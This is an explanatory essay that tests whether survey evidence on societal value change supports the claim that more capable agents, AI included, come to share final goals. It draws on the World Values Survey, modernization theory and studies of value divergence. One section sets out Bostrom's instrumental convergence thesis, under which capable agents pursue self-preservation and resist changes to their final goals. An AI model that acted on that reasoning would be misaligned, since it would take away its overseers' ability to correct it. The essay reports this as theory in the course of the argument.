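# Does evidence on societal value change support the idea that more capable agents come to share goals?

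## The claim, and how societies' values are measured

Value convergence is the idea that agents come to want the same things as they become more capable. An agent here is anything that pursues aims, such as a person, a society or an AI system, and its capability is how well it can achieve whatever it aims at. Some philosophers defend versions of the idea on purely conceptual grounds. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the opposite view in *General Purpose Intelligence*, finds it "surprisingly common" for people to argue that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally.

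There is also an argument from history. Over the past few generations many countries have become richer, better educated and technologically stronger, and in a good number of them people have also come to accept divorce, to support equal treatment of women and to care less about obedience in children. If societies with different religions and different pasts drift toward one set of values as they gain capability, then perhaps capability itself leads there, and a very capable machine would arrive at the same place. In full, the argument runs:

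1. As societies became more capable, their values converged.
2. The rise in capability caused the convergence.
3. The same cause would also operate in agents that are not human.
4. So capable AI systems will tend to share final goals.

Each step can fail while the ones before it hold. Societies might have converged because they imported films, laws and schoolbooks from rich countries, rather than because they grew richer themselves, in which case step 2 is false. Or wealth might have caused the convergence through something peculiar to humans, such as no longer having to fear hunger, which would cast doubt on step 3. Step 4 leaves unclear how similar agents' goals would be. In Armstrong's version, all human-designed superintelligences (AI systems better than the best humans at nearly everything) would have one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the range of goals that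 humans have now. The historical argument could be used to support a weaker conclusion, that capable agents resemble each other more than less capable ones do. The following sections test the steps in turn.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and orthogonality

Step 4 concerns final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps achieve other goals. For most people, money and a driving licence are instrumental goals.

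The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, built two theses on this distinction. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is close to capability as defined above. If intelligence and final goals were the two axes of a graph, nearly every point would stand for a possible agent. One such agent is a superb planner whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi, and another is an equally good planner that wants to count the grains of sand on a particular island. An agent can search for effective plans in the same way whatever its final goal is.

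Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong goes further and concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to look up.

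One objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent might discover moral truths and be moved to act by knowing them. Bostrom has several replies. David Hume held that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, and if he was right, the objection fails. Even if Hume was wrong, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might be extremely intelligent and never form beliefs of the motivating kind. If full rationality includes sensitivity to moral facts, an agent could lack that sensitivity and still plan very well. These replies work because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly. They leave open whether agents that plan well also tend, in practice, to develop moral sensitivity.

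That gap matters because people use "orthogonality" for two claims of very different strength. On the weak reading, any pairing is possible: for nearly every level of capability *c* and every final goal *g*, there could be an agent with both. On the strong reading, capability tells us little about which goals to expect. In symbols, among the agents that actually come into existence,

P(*g* | *c*) ≈ P(*g*),

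so that learning how capable an agent is hardly changes the odds on what it wants. The weak reading can be true and the strong one false. Nothing prevents a man of two metres from becoming a jockey, yet anyone who hears that a stranger rides racehorses for a living would bet on a short one.

Bostrom's definition is the weak reading. He explains in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Armstrong's main thesis is also about what can exist. For AI systems that humans could build, Armstrong argues that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. This is still a claim about what goals an agent *could* have, although it sounds like the strong reading. Armstrong adds that real AI systems will come from particular teams using particular methods, probably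 aimed at a narrow range of possible goals. So neither paper gives much reason to accept or reject the strong reading.

Survey data can bear only on the strong reading. Even if every rich society on Earth held identical values, a rich society with different values would still be possible, and so would a machine with different goals. A single odd case would confirm that one more pairing is possible, but this is the part of the thesis least in need of evidence. Surveys can, however, reveal an association between capability and values. If the two are closely correlated across a hundred societies, then P(*g* | *c*) differs from P(*g*) at least for societies, and steps 2 and 3 determine how far that applies to anything else.

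Bostrom's second thesis is instrumental convergence. Some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

- self-preservation, since an agent that still exists later can do more for its goals;
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present final goals;
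- cognitive enhancement;
- better technology;
- more resources.

The machine that calculates pi and the one that counts sand would both have reason to pursue all five, even though they would share no final goal. Similar behaviour is therefore poor evidence of similar final goals. Survey answers have the same weakness. Someone who favours university for girls may value equality for its own sake or may want a second good income for the household, and a standard question records the attitude but not the reason for it.

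Goal-content integrity also bears more directly on step 4. An agent is more likely to achieve its current final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to resist any change in them, including a change toward values that other capable agents hold. Bostrom says an agent might still rewrite its own goals in some circumstances, for example so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or because others have preferences about what it wants. He also observes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift. For example, some people who do not much care for children decide to have one, expecting that they will come to love the child for its own sake. Trends among human societies therefore describe agents that do not guard their goals very closely.

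### The World Values Survey

Most of the evidence on step 1 comes from the World Values Survey, a series of national surveys on religion, family, gender roles, work, politics and tolerance. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study, and researchers have repeated it in waves, nominally every five years. The Policy Institute at King's reports in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* that the survey has had more than 450,000 respondents in 120 countries since 1981.

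Coverage has changed a good deal between waves. *Values Change the World*, a World Values Survey brochure from about 2008, reports that the first wave (1981–1984) covered 20 countries and 25,000 people, and the fourth (1999–2004) 67 countries and 96,000 people. The European Values Study's *new dataset versions* reports that the European study and the seventh World Values Survey wave (2017–2022) together covered 92 countries or regions and more than 156,000 respondents. The eighth wave began in Canada and Thailand in January 2024, and the World Values Survey (2025) planned to include over 80 countries by the end of 2026.

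As a result, world averages from 1981 and 2022 describe different sets of countries. Measuring change requires countries with at least two surveys, and the longest series come mostly from societies that were already developed when the project began. The brochure's assessment of convergence between 1981 and 2007 used about 20 countries.

In each country, a national team draws a representative sample of adults living in private households, whatever their citizenship or language. The World Values Survey required at least 1,000 respondents per country up to 2012. Since 2017 it has required an effective sample of 1,200, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people. An effective sample of 1,200 is one that gives the same precision as 1,200 people picked purely at random. With 1,000 people picked at random, the margin of error on a percentage is about three points either way. That is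 precise enough for large differences between countries but less reliable for small changes from one wave to the next.

Usually an interviewer visits the respondent at home. Some countries have used postal questionnaires, and online responses began with the sixth wave. People may answer a question about homosexuality differently online than to an interviewer in their home. The master questionnaire is in English, and national teams translate it into every language spoken by at least 15 percent of the population. In the fifth wave, the World Values Survey let each country omit up to 12 questions.

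Each wave draws a fresh sample, so the people who answered in Japan in 2019 are not, except by chance, those who answered there in 1981. The surveys can therefore show that a country's average moved, but not directly that any individual changed their mind, because the average also moves through cohort replacement, when older people die and younger people with different values take their place. Researchers can partly separate the two by following a birth cohort, comparing people born in the 1950s who answered in one wave with other people born in the 1950s who answered in the next. Only a panel, which interviews the same people again, can show individual change directly, and panels are rare in this field. Mark Boukes's *World Value Survey* project has added one in the Netherlands, with interviews in 2012, 2020 and 2026.

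Interviewers typically ask whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, whether men make better political leaders, and whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) includes these three questions, along with others on how wrong divorce, abortion and homosexuality are, in a measure that comes from the World Values Survey. Interviewers also list qualities, such as independence, imagination and obedience, and ask which ones children should learn at home.

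### Two axes and one index

Hundreds of answers are hard to compare across a hundred countries, so researchers combine them into a few measures. Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers. They found two, and the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map plots countries on them.

The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Near the traditional pole, religion is very important, people stress deference to authority and ties between parents and children, national pride is high, and most people reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. Secular-rational societies have the opposite preferences. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to self-expression values. People at the self-expression end care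 more about quality of life, tolerate foreigners and gay people, support gender equality and want a say in decisions at work and in politics. According to the World Values Survey, the two axes account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on the key questions. That figure covers only the questions the researchers selected, and the map doesn't include values that nobody asked about.

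Welzel later refined the self-expression axis into a narrower measure, emancipative values, which are values that favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. The catalogue entry for QoG's *Emancipative Values Index* (QoG is the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg) lists twelve items in four domains:

| Domain | What the three items cover |
|---|---|
| Reproductive choice | Acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality |
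| Gender equality | Women's equal access to education, jobs and power |
| People's voice | Priority for free speech and for a say in national, local and job affairs |
| Personal autonomy | Independence and imagination as qualities for a child, and obedience not among them |

A person scores 0 by giving the least emancipative answer to all twelve items and 1 by giving the most emancipative answer to all twelve. The country's score is the plain average over its respondents. This makes the index easy to read, but equal scores do not guarantee equal values. Two countries can both score 0.5 when one is tolerant of divorce but strict about obedience and the other is the reverse. Researchers also dispute whether the twelve items are related to one another in the same way in every country.

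The argument from history requires a measure of capability too. Most studies use income per head or years of schooling. Welzel's *Online Appendix* to *Freedom Rising* measures technology with the World Bank's knowledge index for 1995, which averages scores for education (university enrolment, for example), innovation (patents per 10,000 inhabitants) and information technology (internet hosts per 1,000 inhabitants). It rescales the index from 0 to 1 and sorts countries by thirds into traditional, industrial and knowledge economies. These measures are reasonable proxies for what a society can get done, but they are also correlated with other things, such as cities, small families and contact with foreigners, which becomes a difficulty at step 2.

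### Shared direction, convergence, divergence and path dependence

Two countries' values can move in the same direction without converging. If country A moves from 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale like Welzel's over thirty years, and country B moves from 0.4 to 0.7, both become markedly more liberal, but the gap between them is still 0.2.

Shared direction means that societies' values move the same way over time, whether or not the gaps between them shrink. Convergence means that the differences shrink, over time or as capability rises, and divergence means that they grow. Direction and distance are separate questions, so the patterns can combine:

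| Pattern | Country A | Country B | Gap at start | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction, constant gap | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shared direction with convergence | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Shared direction with divergence | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Convergence without shared direction | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

For more than two countries, researchers measure spread instead of the gap, using, for example, the standard deviation of the country scores or the average distance between pairs of countries. Social scientists have variously predicted that societies' values will converge, stay different or grow further apart. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested these competing predictions on surveys from 76 national cultures.

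The phrase "over time or as capability rises" combines two different tests. Suppose that capability alone determines a society's values, and that society B grows rich while society A stays poor. Their values will then move further apart each year, so divergence over time does not by itself refute a link between capability and values. Testing that link requires comparing the values of equally capable societies. Convergence over time is also weaker evidence for the link than it seems, since A might copy B's values without getting any richer.

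Values are path dependent when where they end up, or how far they lag, depends on their starting point and early events as well as present conditions. This is a claim about causes, so a single gap cannot reveal it. Let *v* be a society's values, *c* its present capability and other present conditions, and *h* its history. Then *v* = *f*(*c*) without path dependence, and *v* = *f*(*c*, *h*) with it. If A and B now have the same income, schooling and technology, the first formula predicts the same score for both. Scores of 0.5 and 0.7 would then point to something in their pasts, perhaps a state church or forty years of communist rule.

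History might affect only the timing of A's change. A and B both gain 0.1 per decade, so A is now where B was twenty years ago. If B levels off at 0.8 and A keeps rising until it reaches 0.8 too, history only delayed A. If A levels off at 0.6, history changed where A ends up. The two cases look the same during the thirty years in the example, and the real surveys go back only to 1981. Countries with different pasts usually differ in other ways too, so *c* may also have left out a present-day difference that nobody measured, such as in inequality or physical safety.

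## The case that wealth and education move societies toward the same values

The best-known defence of steps 1 and 2 is modernization theory, which holds that economic development changes a society's politics and values in systematic ways. Its early proponents tended to equate modernization with Westernization. They expected religion and ethnic traditions to die out as factories, cities and schools spread, and industrial societies everywhere to become much like the West. In 1959 the political sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that development leads to democracy because it changes how people act, but nobody yet had surveys from enough countries to test this.

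*Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) presents a revised theory that drops several of these expectations. Religion and ethnic traditions survived. Industrialization has led to fascism and communism as well as to democracy, and by 2010 a non-Western country, Japan, led the world in life expectancy. In the revised theory, development changes values in two stages. Industrialization moves people from traditional toward secular-rational values, but it also brings bureaucracy and centralized authority. The growth of service and knowledge work then moves them toward self-expression values, partly because these jobs require people to use their own judgement.

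Societies can also go backwards. *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God* (2026) mentions the religious revival in post-Soviet countries in the 1990s as a common counterexample to the idea that religion declines with development. Inglehart and Welzel would expect such a reversal after an economic collapse. They also hold, as Inglehart and Wayne Baker argued in 2000, that a society's religion and history have a lasting effect on its values. So even the theory's leading defenders are more confident that societies move in the same direction than that their values converge.

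### Scarcity, childhood and cohort replacement

Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, explains the trend with two hypotheses that he first put forward in the 1970s. The scarcity hypothesis is that people give priority to whatever pressing need they have not yet met. Virtually everyone wants freedom, but someone who is unsure of next month's food will put food first. Inglehart calls economic and physical security materialist priorities, and things like self-expression, belonging and a say in decisions postmaterialist ones. Postmaterialist priorities depend crucially on existential security, the feeling that one can take survival for granted. Income and a welfare state both contribute to that feeling, so two equally rich countries can differ in how secure their people feel.

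The socialization hypothesis is that people's basic values are largely fixed by adulthood. Someone who grew up poor in the 1930s will tend to keep materialist priorities through the comfortable 1960s. If both hypotheses are right, prosperity changes a society's values slowly, mainly as people who grew up with it replace older generations. Inglehart estimates that it takes 15 or 20 years from the start of a prosperous era until the first people who grew up in it can vote.

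In 1970, surveys in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands asked people to choose the most important goals from a list that included fighting rising prices, maintaining order and protecting free speech. Materialists, who chose prices and order, outnumbered postmaterialists, who chose goals such as free speech, by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, but postmaterialists were slightly more numerous among those under 25. The young may have been postmaterialist because they grew up in greater security, and would stay that way, or people may become more materialist with age, in which case society as a whole would not change.

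Inglehart followed the same birth cohorts through surveys up to 2006. Their values shifted together with economic conditions, especially inflation, but the cohorts did not become more materialist as they aged, and most were slightly more postmaterialist at the end. In the early 1970s there were four materialists for every postmaterialist in the six countries, but by 2006 postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists. In the United States, the ratio went from three materialists for every postmaterialist to one materialist for every two postmaterialists. If ageing caused the gap in values between old and young, the gap should appear everywhere, but Inglehart reports that both groups hold about equally traditional values in low-income societies that have had little growth for fifty years.

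Cohort replacement explains only part of the change, because many adults must also have changed their minds. In five of these countries (all but Belgium), the share of people who said that homosexuality is never justifiable fell from 44 percent in 1981 to 21 percent in 2006. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, who were in their forties by 2006, the share in 1981 was already 34 percent. If they and everyone older had kept their opinions, over a third of the older half of the population would still have said "never" in 2006, and the overall share could have been 21 percent only if almost nobody in the younger half said the same. Inglehart accepts that current conditions affect these attitudes too.

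The shift toward postmaterialism has also slowed. In the 2006 survey, people born after 1965 were, if anything, slightly less postmaterialist than those born in the two decades before. Inglehart attributes this to rising inequality, welfare cuts and youth unemployment, which stopped security from rising even though the economy grew. This explanation is consistent with the scarcity hypothesis, but he offered it after seeing the result. It also implies that growth in average income is not enough to keep values changing.

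### Rich and poor countries

Differences between countries also fit the theory. In Inglehart's figures, materialists outnumber postmaterialists by 55 to 1 in Pakistan, while postmaterialists outnumber materialists by 5 to 1 in Sweden. Inglehart and Welzel find that self-expression values have a correlation of 0.81 with income per head across 86 societies, so income statistically accounts for about two thirds of the variation. The correlation with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, is 0.75. Within the 29 richest societies, the correlation with income is only 0.43, which corresponds to less than a fifth of the variation.

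Education is harder to reconcile with this case, because graduates' values differ between countries. Inglehart and Welzel found that highly educated Chinese have quite different values from highly educated Japanese, and that American graduates are closer to less-educated Americans than to European graduates. Nationality explains far more of the variation than education, occupation or income does. This is consistent with the theory, because security and shared upbringing are features of whole societies, but it counts against the simpler idea that educated people reach the same conclusions wherever they live.

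Almost all rich countries have moved toward self-expression values in recent decades while keeping their relative positions. Country scores on the two axes of the cultural map have correlations of 0.95 and 0.92 from one survey wave to the next. These figures do not settle whether values converge, because a correlation of 1 would stay the same if every gap between countries halved. Studies that measure the gaps disagree. *Cultures and Persons*, a 2019 review, reports that emancipative values rose in almost every country, but fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Defenders of convergence have to explain this difference, and they would say that security rose faster in some places than in others.

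### From resources to values to rights

Welzel extended the theory to explain why people demand democracy. *The Human Empowerment Model of Societal Development* (2011) distinguishes what people are able, willing and allowed to do. Ability depends on "action resources", meaning tools, skills and connections. Willingness depends on emancipative values, and permission depends on legal freedoms.

Welzel and Inglehart (2013), in *Evolution, empowerment and emancipation*, argue that technology gives ordinary people more resources, which makes freedom more useful to them. A literate trader with savings, for example, can gain much more from the right to travel or publish than a farmer with nothing to sell. People then come to value freedom and eventually demand laws that guarantee it. On this account, freedom begins as an instrumental goal, and people later value it more generally.

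Welzel tested the order in which resources, values and freedoms develop by dividing the populations of 80 countries into five birth cohorts and checking whether the three predict one another from one period to later ones. In *The Human Empowerment Sequence and the Development of Libertarian Values*, Dunn, Griffiths and Lamb (2017) say there is strong evidence that resources must come first. To test the link from values to democracy, Inglehart and Welzel used the wave of democratization around 1990. The countries that moved furthest toward democracy afterwards were those with stronger self-expression values than their existing level of democracy would suggest. This gap between values and democracy accounted for about 52 percent of the variation in how far countries moved.

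The last link, from these values to democratization, is the most contested. Dahlum and Knutsen, in *Democracy by Demand* (2015), ran regressions that followed countries over time and concluded that the values do not drive democratization. *Pitfalls in the Study of Democratization*, a reply, argues that such regressions miss a demand for freedom that builds for decades under a stable dictatorship and then suddenly brings it down.

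Spaiser, Ranganathan and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of Democracy, Development and Cultural Values*, dispute the order altogether. They fitted many alternative equations to data from 65 countries between 1981 and 2006 and compared how well each one explained the yearly changes. In the best model, democracy grows once the Human Development Index passes a threshold, and emancipative values come last. If *E* stands for emancipative values, *H* for human development and *D* for democracy with protection of human rights, then

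d*E*/d*t* = *k* × *H* × *D*,

where *k* is a positive constant. Emancipative values rise fastest where development and rights are both high. *Emancipating Sexuality*, by contrast, reports that in fifty societies with at least ten years of data, changes in emancipative values went along with changes in people's life opportunities but not with changes in their civic rights. The two studies disagree about rights. They agree that better material conditions go with later or simultaneous growth in emancipative values, and that is the link on which step 2 depends.

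### Predicting countries that nobody had surveyed

It is easier to explain survey results after seeing them than to predict them. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, therefore used a simple formula to estimate where 64 societies would fall on the cultural map in the surveys of 1999–2001. Twelve of these societies, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, had never taken part before. For the axis from survival to self-expression values, the formula was

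score = constant + 0.031*G* + 0.0093*S* − 0.0175*Y* + 1.06*Z*.

*G* is income per head in thousands of dollars, *S* is the percentage of the workforce in services, and *Y* is the number of years under communist rule. *Z* represents cultural heritage. Inglehart and Welzel sorted the countries into nine zones, such as Protestant Europe, Latin America and the Islamic countries. They used earlier survey waves to calculate how far each zone's countries typically lay from the position their economies and communist past would predict. The formula for the axis from traditional to secular-rational values has different weights and uses the percentage of the workforce in industry instead of services.

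The difference in heritage between Protestant Europe (*Z* = 0.54) and sub-Saharan Africa (*Z* = −0.45) changes the predicted score by about 1.05. Income per head would have to rise by roughly $34,000 to have the same effect. Forty years of communist rule lowers the predicted score by 0.70.

The average error was 0.36 on one axis and 0.37 on the other, on a map where each axis runs from about −2 to +2. The prediction for South Africa was almost exactly right, while the prediction for Sweden was off by an average of 0.92. For the twelve new societies the average error was 0.34, no worse than for the rest. Iran's predicted position was within 0.15 of its actual position on both axes. The prediction for self-expression values in Vietnam was far too low, at −0.88 compared with 0.27 in the survey.

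This test was only partly blind. The zone factors came from earlier waves, but Inglehart and Welzel appear to have estimated the weights from the same 1999–2001 scores that they then predicted. With so few weights and 64 societies, this probably made the predictions look only slightly more accurate. The comparisons they chose were also easy to beat. Guessing the midpoint of every survey scale gives an average error of 1.43 for the new societies, and placing each society at the world average gives 0.99. Compared with using the world average, their predictions reduced the error from 1.26 to 0.26 for traditional versus secular-rational values, but only from 0.67 to 0.42 for self-expression values, which matter most to the argument about wealth.

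How much of the success was due to the economy? Income alone explained 60 percent of the variation in self-expression values across the 64 societies, but only 14 percent on the traditional axis. Adding the other variables raised these figures to 84 and 80 percent. It is hard to divide the credit, because the zones differ in wealth: Protestant Europe is rich and sub-Saharan Africa is poor. In a related analysis, Inglehart and Welzel worked out how much each set of variables explained alone and how much the two explained together. Subtracting one from the other gives the following shares of the variation:

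| Axis | Economy only | Heritage only | Either one | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | 20% | 43% | 13% | 24% |
| Survival to self-expression | 26% | 3% | 50% | 21% |

The 50 percent in the bottom row is the main difficulty, because either economic causes or culture could explain all of it. Inglehart and Welzel split it evenly, which they admit is crude, and say that only a much longer series of surveys could give a precise answer. The top row is less ambiguous. A country's religious and political past greatly improves predictions of how religious and deferential its people are, even after accounting for its wealth.

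Before the 2005–2006 surveys, they also published forecasts for 122 countries, including the share of people who would say that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. The forecasts for France, Britain, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands average 18 percent, and Inglehart later reported 20 percent for the five together in 2006. These five were easy to forecast, because the forecast for a country with earlier surveys was the old result adjusted for the trend, and their figure had already been 23 percent around 2000.

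### Whether values change before wealth does

If tolerance and secularism lead to wealth, rather than the other way round, wealth and values will still be correlated, but step 2 has the cause backwards. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018) argue in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century* that this is roughly what happened. Their surveys began only in 1990, so they estimated the values of earlier decades from the answers of people born in them, using people born in the 1920s, for instance, to represent the 1920s. They then compared the resulting series, which covered up to ten decades for each of 109 countries, with historical income.

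Ruck and colleagues then tested whether income and secularization each predicted the other two or three decades later, after accounting for the other's past level. Secularization predicted later income, with an increase of one standard deviation going with an extra $2,800 per head after twenty years and $5,000 after thirty. Past income did not predict later secularization. Higher education predicted later income but not later secularization. When they added tolerance of things like divorce, abortion and homosexuality to the analysis, tolerance predicted later income and secularization no longer did.

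They concluded that economic growth did not cause secularization. They did not claim that secularization caused growth, since something else could have caused both and affected religion sooner. They also did not test whether income predicts later tolerance, which is closer to what Welzel means by emancipative values. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson ran such a test, with two broader measures of values, in *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* (2020). Secular-rational values predicted later income and schooling, and cosmopolitan values, such as trust in foreigners and minorities, predicted later democracy. Income, schooling and democracy did not predict either kind of value.

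A defender of modernization theory would question how the method dates values. If a woman born in Britain in 1935 became less religious during the boom of the 1960s and answered a survey in 1995, the method would record her views as values of the 1930s, and an effect of the boom would appear to come before it. The method therefore depends on Inglehart's socialization hypothesis being almost exactly right, and the figures on homosexuality suggest that it is not. Ruck and colleagues found that differences between birth cohorts stayed the same across survey waves in about 90 percent of the countries they could test, but the differences would also stay the same if every cohort had become more secular by the same amount. Their regressions allow each country its own baseline, which should remove part of the problem, and in 2020 they reported that simulations with slow changes of this kind did not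 alter the order of events.

A weaker reply is that "past income" in the main 2018 analysis means income before the respondents were born, whereas Inglehart's theory concerns the conditions in which they grew up. Ruck and colleagues anticipated this. When they matched each cohort to income ten and twenty years after its birth, secularization still came first. A more promising reply is that the theory is about security, not income. Life expectancy is a better indicator of security, and in the 2020 study it also changed early and predicted later education and democracy, but it did not predict values.

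Studies of the decades that the surveys cover find a larger role for wealth. According to *Cultures and Persons*, Welzel found in 49 countries that wealth predicted growth in emancipative values and that these values predicted growth in wealth, although he had to extrapolate some of the missing scores. Spaiser and colleagues found that emancipative values had no overall effect on human development, because they were associated with longer lives but slower income growth. Most likely, wealth and values influence each other, and wealth has affected values more strongly since 1981 than it did earlier in the twentieth century. Step 2 then holds in a weaker form, in which rising wealth is one of several causes of the change.

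### What a defender would infer

Wealth and values are correlated across societies, whichever came first, so a defender can fairly reject the strong reading of the orthogonality thesis for societies. Correlation alone doesn't show that wealth changes values, but the defender can use Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis to explain how it might. On this account, people in poor countries already want freedom, and security lets them act on that wish. Capability therefore changes which of their shared goals come first and need not give them new ones. Some defenders would add that secure and educated people are better at recognizing moral truths, but Inglehart's explanation does not need this.

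On this view, convergence depends on how far security spreads and on whether the richest countries level off. In 2008 Inglehart thought that China and India, whose economies were then growing at about 10 and 7 percent a year, were still in early industrialization, when materialism rises. If growth continued, he expected both countries to produce generations that take survival for granted and should therefore be more postmaterialist than their parents.

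## The case that societies' values stay apart or grow further apart

Some social theorists accept that countries such as China and India are modernizing but deny that this will bring their values closer to those of Europe or North America. They think a society can build factories, universities and hospitals while keeping its own moral outlook, and may defend that outlook more confidently once it is rich. If they are right, step 1 of the argument from history is false.

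### Modern without becoming Western

In *The Clash of Civilizations?* (1993), the political scientist Samuel Huntington divided humanity into civilizations, the broadest cultural groups to which people belong. He thought that the divisions between them, in religion, history, language and tradition, were deep and becoming more important. In *The Clash of Civilizations and the Remaking of World Order* (1996), he argued that modernization would not remove these divisions. One of his reasons was that Western Europe already had the rule of law, representative assemblies and a tradition of individual rights before it began to modernize in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. He concluded that these are features of the West rather than of modern life, so other societies can modernize without them. But a trait can have more than one cause, so modernization might still encourage individualism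 elsewhere even if it did not create it in Europe.

Huntington also predicted that a poor non-Western country would at first take both technology and culture from the West, then borrow less culture as modernization sped up, and later see its people return to their own traditions. He thought they would return because economic and military power makes people more confident in their own culture, and because the loss of traditional social ties leaves individuals in search of an identity, which religion can provide. His examples of countries that became modern without becoming Western include Japan, Singapore, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. If Huntington is right, a country's survey answers should move toward Western ones while it is poor and away from them once it is rich.

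He did not expect trade and travel to make people more alike either, because people define themselves by what sets them apart from those around them. He quotes the political scientist Donald Horowitz's example of an Ibo, who is an Ibo in Lagos, a Nigerian in London and an African in New York.

The sociologist S. N. Eisenstadt (2000), in *Multiple Modernities*, agreed that modernization differs from Westernization, but rejected the idea of a clash between a modern West and traditional civilizations. He argued that a society becomes modern when people stop taking the social order for granted and start arguing about how to change it. Their answers can differ widely. Europe alone produced liberal democracy, communism and fascism, and the United States and Latin America developed their own variants of modernity. Eisenstadt counted even religious fundamentalists as modern, because they try to remake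 society through political action, much as communists did.

Eisenstadt accepted that most modernizing societies have changed in some of the same ways, including the growth of cities, mass education and more individualistic attitudes, but he expected them to keep organizing and justifying these things differently. This is hard to test with surveys, because even if every country came to accept divorce to the same degree, he could still point to differences in family law or in people's reasons for accepting it.

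John Tomlinson, in *Globalization and Cultural Identity* (2003), disputes the common belief that globalization destroys local identities. He argues that globalization spreads modern institutions, such as state schools, legal systems and national media, which teach people to see themselves as members of a nation. It also strengthens rival ethnic and religious identities, as in Yugoslavia after communism. He gives the example of a chain of shops in China that sells dresses in the style of the old Manchu elite. The chain exists because China opened its economy to the world, and its customers choose these dresses over European and American brands.

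Tomlinson doesn't predict what happens as incomes rise, and he writes about identity rather than values. A woman who wears such a dress to express her Chinese identity may have the same opinion of divorce as a woman in Paris. His argument gives a reason why contact between countries might not make them more alike, but it doesn't establish whether their values have stayed apart.

### Measuring the distance between countries

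Most earlier studies of the World Values Survey tracked the average level of particular values. Jackson and Medvedev instead measured how far apart countries were. They used the answers of 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in at least two waves between 1981 and 2022. Of the 1,011 questions in the survey's combined file, they kept 40 that were asked in all seven waves and that concern values in a broad sense, from cheating on taxes to confidence in churches. They put the answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated each country's average.

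From these averages they built two measures. Value variation is the standard deviation of the country averages on one question in one wave. If it rises, countries are moving apart on that question. Value distinctiveness describes a single country. If *m* is the country's average on a question and *M* is the median of all the countries' averages in that wave, its distance on that question is

*d* = |*m* − *M*|.

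In the third wave, for example, the median for whether children should learn hard work was 0.55. Albania's average was 0.57, so its distance was 0.02. Albania's distinctiveness score combines its distances for all 40 questions.

Both measures rose, and variation increased over time on 27 of the 40 questions. From the first wave to the last, it grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on the importance of obedience in children. The other three of the seven questions with the strongest divergence concerned divorce, suicide and abortion. Countries generally diverged more on questions more closely related to Welzel's emancipative values (a correlation of 0.54). Jackson and Medvedev found no significant correlation for secular values.

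The change across all 40 questions was much smaller than the change for homosexuality. In *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (2026), the cultural psychologist Thomas Talhelm puts the overall rise in variation at 28 percent. On a scale from 0 to 1, average distinctiveness rose by about 0.003 per wave, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. Countries have moved far apart on a few questions about sex, death and obedience, but only slightly apart on the rest taken together.

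### Whether the changing list of countries explains the result

The 141 percent does not mean that a fixed group of countries moved apart by that much, because the list of countries changed between waves. One part of Jackson and Medvedev's analysis used data from 11 countries in the first wave and 52 in the seventh, and adding countries can widen the spread even if nobody changes their mind.

Change within countries had a significant effect on distinctiveness, while new countries joining the survey did not. The analysis was also repeated with the 54 countries that had taken part in at least three waves, the 32 with at least four and the 18 with at least five, and distinctiveness rose by about 0.003 per wave in each group.

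The strictest test used the same 33 countries in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Their distinctiveness was about 0.01 higher in both later decades than in the 1990s, but did not differ significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. This plateau may mean the divergence is temporary. The results also held when Jackson and Medvedev rescaled the questions differently, weighted the samples by demographic group and allowed for neighbouring countries influencing one another. The divergence is therefore real for these questions, although it is small among the 33 countries.

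The paper acknowledges that its 40 questions don't cover everything people value and that other questions could give a different result. National samples may also miss some groups, such as indigenous peoples. The period from 1981 to 2022 followed decolonization and included the end of the Cold War, so it may not be typical.

### Which countries moved

On the seven most divergent questions, average answers became steadily more emancipative in Europe, Oceania and North and South America, but hardly changed in Asia and Africa. For these questions, this contradicts both convergence and, at least at the level of continents, the weaker claim that societies' values move in the same direction.

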